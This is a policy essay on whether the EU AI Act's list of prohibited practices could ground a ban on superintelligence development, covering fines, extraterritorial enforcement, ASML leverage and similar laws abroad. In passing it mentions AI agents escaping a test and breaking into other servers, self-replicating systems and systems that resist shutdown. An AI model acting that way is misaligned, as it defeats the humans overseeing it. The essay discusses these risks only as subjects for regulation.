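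Even $1.4 billion is too high for that date, because it is based on annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The Act counts turnover in the previous financial year, which is always the lower figure for a fast-growing company. OpenAI's revenue for the whole of 2025 was about $13 billion, which would limit a fine in 2026 to about $0.9 billion.

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine times the chance of paying it exceeds the company's expected gain. Suppose the managers of a $500 billion company think that building the first superintelligence would raise its value by a tenth, or $50 billion. A $1.4 billion fine would be about 36 times too small to deter them if they were sure they would have to pay it, and about 71 times too small if they thought the chance was 50%.

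Losing access to the European market might worry them more. If the company earned a fifth of its $20 billion in the EU (a share chosen for illustration), an order to withdraw its products would cost it $4 billion a year, which is still much less than $50 billion.

The Act's concession to small companies could let some developers break a ban on superintelligence development without risking a fine. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the maximum fine is the *lower* of €35 million and 7% of turnover. EU law generally puts a company in this group if it has fewer than 250 employees and a turnover of no more than €50 million, unless larger companies own a substantial part of it. The amount of money it has raised from investors does not matter. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, announced that its first product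 would be a superintelligence and that it would release nothing before that. A company like this has no turnover, so if it qualified as small, its maximum fine would be zero. A drafter adding superintelligence development to the list of prohibited practices would have to exclude it from this concession.

### A fine after the event

Fines work best against harms that happen many times, because the law can miss the first few cases and still prevent later ones. Suppose a software company sells emotion recognition to a hundred offices. An authority finds out about one of them, fines the company and orders it to stop. The employees in that office have already suffered, but the other ninety-nine offices lose the tool too, and competitors see how large the fine is. If they carry on anyway, the next fine can be higher.

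With superintelligence, the first case might be the only one. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so once a disaster would bankrupt it, a disaster ten times worse would cost it nothing extra. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof" problem. Capping fines at 7% of turnover makes the problem worse, because the fine stops rising long before the company runs out of money.

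If the ban covers development, an authority could fine a developer for starting a forbidden training run before any disaster occurs, just as a driver can get a speeding ticket without hitting anyone. Fines are good at discouraging this kind of conduct, an early step that many companies might take many times. It would also help if the authority could order the company to stop at once and fine it for every day it continued.

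The British and American bills also provide for prison sentences. Article 5 does not, and the EU could not simply add them. But it could adopt a directive requiring member states to make a breach a crime if that was essential for enforcing rules the EU had already harmonised, as it did for insider dealing in 2014. The threat of prison might deter managers who treat fines as a business expense, but it would not help against those beyond the reach of European courts.

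### When the training happens elsewhere

Article 5 does not cover a company that trains a model in California and supplies it to nobody in Europe. If the company wants European customers, the EU has more influence, because it can make access to its market depend on what the company does at home.

The AI Act already requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to a recital, this duty applies wherever the model was trained. EU cosmetics law goes further by prohibiting companies from selling a cosmetic in the EU if they relied on new animal tests to show that its ingredients are safe. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that this includes tests carried out abroad. From December 2027, another regulation will ban the sale in the EU of products made with forced labour anywhere in the world.

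A superintelligence ban could use the same method by closing the EU market to any company developing superintelligence anywhere. This would go beyond the existing laws, which exclude only products made in the objectionable way. The company would have to withdraw even a harmless chatbot from Europe because of a separate project. Trading partners would probably object, and European businesses that depended on the chatbot certainly would. The rule would also have no effect on a military project, or on a company that valued superintelligence more than its European sales.

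Collecting a fine abroad can be difficult. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database by scraping billions of photographs from the internet, a practice that Article 5 now prohibits. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands imposed fines and penalties of more than €90 million on it under older privacy law. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, argued that EU law did not apply to it and did not pay. Fines would be easier to collect from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have European subsidiaries and customers, than from Clearview or a start-up that sells nothing.

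### Chip-making machines as leverage

Some campaigners think Europe has stronger leverage than fines. At the February 2026 meeting in Brussels, Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told MEPs that this leverage already exists, because the chips needed to train frontier AI depend on lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, with optics from Carl Zeiss in Germany.

Lithography uses light to print a circuit's pattern onto silicon, and the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light. ASML is the only company that sells machines for this. There is evidence that withholding them works. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship such a machine to China since 2019, and Chinese chipmakers have had to use older equipment that makes advanced chips slower and more expensive to produce.

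Using export controls on ASML's machines against American developers would be much harder. The EU has common rules on exports of sensitive technology, but the Dutch government decides on ASML's licence applications. The United States also has a say, because ASML makes its light sources in San Diego and uses other American technology. The Dutch restricted exports to China largely because the US government asked them to, and it would be unlikely to help them use similar restrictions against OpenAI.

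The effect would also be slow. The chipmakers ASML supplies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States already have many of its machines and would go on making chips with them, and developers would go on using the chips they had already bought. ASML could act faster by refusing to service the machines or supply spare parts. But because a chipmaker can't tell from a wafer whether the finished chips will be used for weather forecasting or for building a superintelligence, that would also cut the supply of chips for phones, cars and hospital equipment, in Europe as much as elsewhere.

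Europe needs American technology at least as much as America needs ASML. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* reports that the Parliament's main political groups warned on 19 May 2026 about the EU's dependence on foreign models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If Washington retaliated by restricting those models or the cloud services that run them, many European companies would be in trouble within days. ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet machines may not last either. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype, though it had not yet produced working chips.

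Fournes also pointed out that the EU's data protection law (GDPR) had changed practices worldwide without American participation, and that the Paris climate agreement had overcome years of American resistance. Neither comparison is as encouraging as he suggests. Many companies adopted GDPR rules worldwide because they wanted European customers and one set of rules was simpler than two. Giving up superintelligence would be a far greater sacrifice for its developers than rewriting a privacy policy. The United States helped negotiate the Paris agreement and joined it in 2016 before leaving it, so the example is better evidence that American policy can change. His argument partly relies on such a change, since he wants a framework ready for a friendlier administration. For now, he faces opposition from the White House, whose adviser Michael Kratsios had just said in India, "We totally reject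 global governance of AI."

ASML's machines would be more useful for enforcing an agreement than for making the United States accept one. If the main powers agreed to limit superintelligence, they could require ASML's customers to report who bought their most advanced chips, and a country that refused inspections could lose access to new machines. Victor Negrescu, a vice-president of the Parliament, made a similarly modest claim at the same meeting, saying that Europeans "can still influence governance structures".

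### Has anyone copied the list?

Some countries outside the EU have passed or drafted bans similar to those on the EU's list, as one would expect if the list were a good model in practice. But most of these bans resemble the EU's only in part, and none of the five texts below bans an AI system for being too capable.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. It provides that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The European Commission had proposed its own ban on social scoring seven months earlier, but UNESCO's experts had been working on their text since 2020, so it is hard to say who influenced whom.

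The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention requires each country to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not list prohibited practices, so a government can comply without banning anything. The European Parliament approved the EU's accession on 11 March 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, has urged states to ratify the convention so that it can enter into force.

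The convention is a better model for a superintelligence ban than the AI Act in one respect. Both exempt research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, but the convention's exemption ends if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The AI Act has no such exception for dangerous laboratory work. A test in which AI agents might escape and break into another company's servers could plausibly meet the convention's condition.

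Among American states, Texas has the AI law closest to Article 5. The law, in force since January 2026, forbids people to develop or deploy AI intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It also forbids social scoring by government bodies and AI made solely to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. An earlier draft was even closer to the EU's list, with bans on emotion recognition and on sorting people by sensitive characteristics, which suggests that its drafters had read Article 5 and were later persuaded to drop part of it. The law mentions development, but it defines a developer as someone whose system is available in Texas, so it would not cover a purely internal project. Its prohibitions also depend on intent, so they are unlikely to cover loss of control of an AI system, which developers rarely intend.

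South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, has no list of prohibited practices. It puts duties on providers of "high-impact" AI and requires safety measures for the most capable models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. South Korea thus followed the EU in regulating models by capability, and neither law bans models above its threshold.

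Brazil's bill most closely resembles the EU's list. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 has an "excessive risk" tier that includes several practices the EU also prohibits, including harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities, predicting crime from personality traits, social scoring by public authorities, and live facial recognition with exceptions for the police. It adds autonomous weapons, which the EU's law does not cover. It also prohibits developing these systems as well as using them, although, like the EU's law, it exempts research and testing before release.

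The list has therefore been a precedent for banning harmful uses of AI, at least in Brazil and probably in Texas. Both texts mention development, which is some encouragement to supporters of a superintelligence ban because it suggests that other legislators need not copy the EU's focus on supply and use. Supporters still have to look to the unpassed bills in London and Washington for a limit on capability.

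### What the Global Call makes of it

The most prominent campaign for an international version of the list is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the MEPs Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky, who both worked on the AI Act. The signatories want governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

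The campaign cites the EU's "unacceptable risk" tier as evidence that a ban on superintelligence development would have precedents. It lists the tier alongside the UNESCO recommendation, the Council of Europe's convention, a 2024 understanding between the United States and China that humans should control nuclear weapons, and voluntary promises that AI companies made in Seoul. The EU's tier is the strongest of these precedents because it is the only one with fines attached, and the others are weak without them.

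The organisers offer examples of possible red lines without endorsing any, and they do not ask other countries to copy Article 5. Some of the examples would fit easily into the EU's list, such as bans on social scoring and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Others go much further. One would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation, and another would prohibit developing any system that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of it.

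The campaign classes both as red lines on AI behaviours, but their wording covers what a system can do and applies from development onward. The self-improvement example is therefore in effect a capability-based prohibition, and would probably apply to a superintelligence project earlier than a ban on the finished system would. It would need a careful definition of "significantly", since developers already use AI to help write the code for its successors.

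To enforce the red lines, the campaign suggests a treaty, national regulators that license advanced AI, and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check compliance. The EU has national regulators but no general licensing system for advanced AI, and its inspectors have no authority outside Europe. As of late 2026, no such treaty exists.

### The Parliament's resolution of 12 November

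A European Parliament resolution calls for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, which seems like a step towards banning superintelligence, but most of the resolution covers other subjects. According to The Brussels Times, it addresses AI in lawmaking, elections and public administration, and proposes a parliamentary "AI observatory" and new rights to algorithmic transparency and to the protection of one's likeness. TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı* notes that the resolution is not binding.

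The draft report that led to the resolution, Kefalogiannis's *σχετικά με τις θεσμικές πτυχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), already compared AI to mid-twentieth-century nuclear technology and called for a global convention or treaty. The European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026) announced a meeting with national parliamentarians in April to discuss a possible convention. By the time the constitutional affairs committee voted, the text referred to treaties on nuclear non-proliferation, according to *ЕП*, a Bulgarian report from Таралеж.

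Neither the draft nor news reports of the adopted text mention superintelligence. Kefalogiannis wanted a treaty to prevent systemic risks, but his examples were AI systems that make things up and the loss of jobs. Calea Europeană's *Parlamentul European cere reguli mai stricte pentru utilizarea inteligenței artificiale*, which summarises the Parliament's press release, says the resolution calls for safeguards from the development stage, as long as they do not unduly hold back innovation or competitiveness. The mention of development is welcome for anyone who wants the EU to address more than supply and use, but the condition would be hard to reconcile with a ban.

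The Commission, too, seems to want something milder than a ban. Soares reports that in the Parliament's October debate on AI governance, Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that AI "knows no border" and that the EU wanted to work with others on evaluating models, verification and security. A treaty would need these, but countries can do all of them without prohibiting anything.

Nuclear non-proliferation is also an odd model for a complete ban. Under the 1968 treaty, five countries may keep their nuclear weapons while they negotiate disarmament, and the other members promise not to acquire any. An AI treaty built the same way could let the United States and China go on developing superintelligence and forbid it to everyone else. The useful part is the inspections, which rely on every bomb needing enriched uranium or plutonium. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, so Europe's lithography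 machines, which are used to make them, could matter.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Global Call also cites, is closer to what the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence want. It bans every member from developing chemical weapons, with no exception for great powers, and has its own inspectors. But it defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose, because many toxic chemicals have ordinary industrial uses. A company could want a superintelligence for a legitimate purpose such as medical research, so a treaty modeled on the convention would still need a limit on capability.
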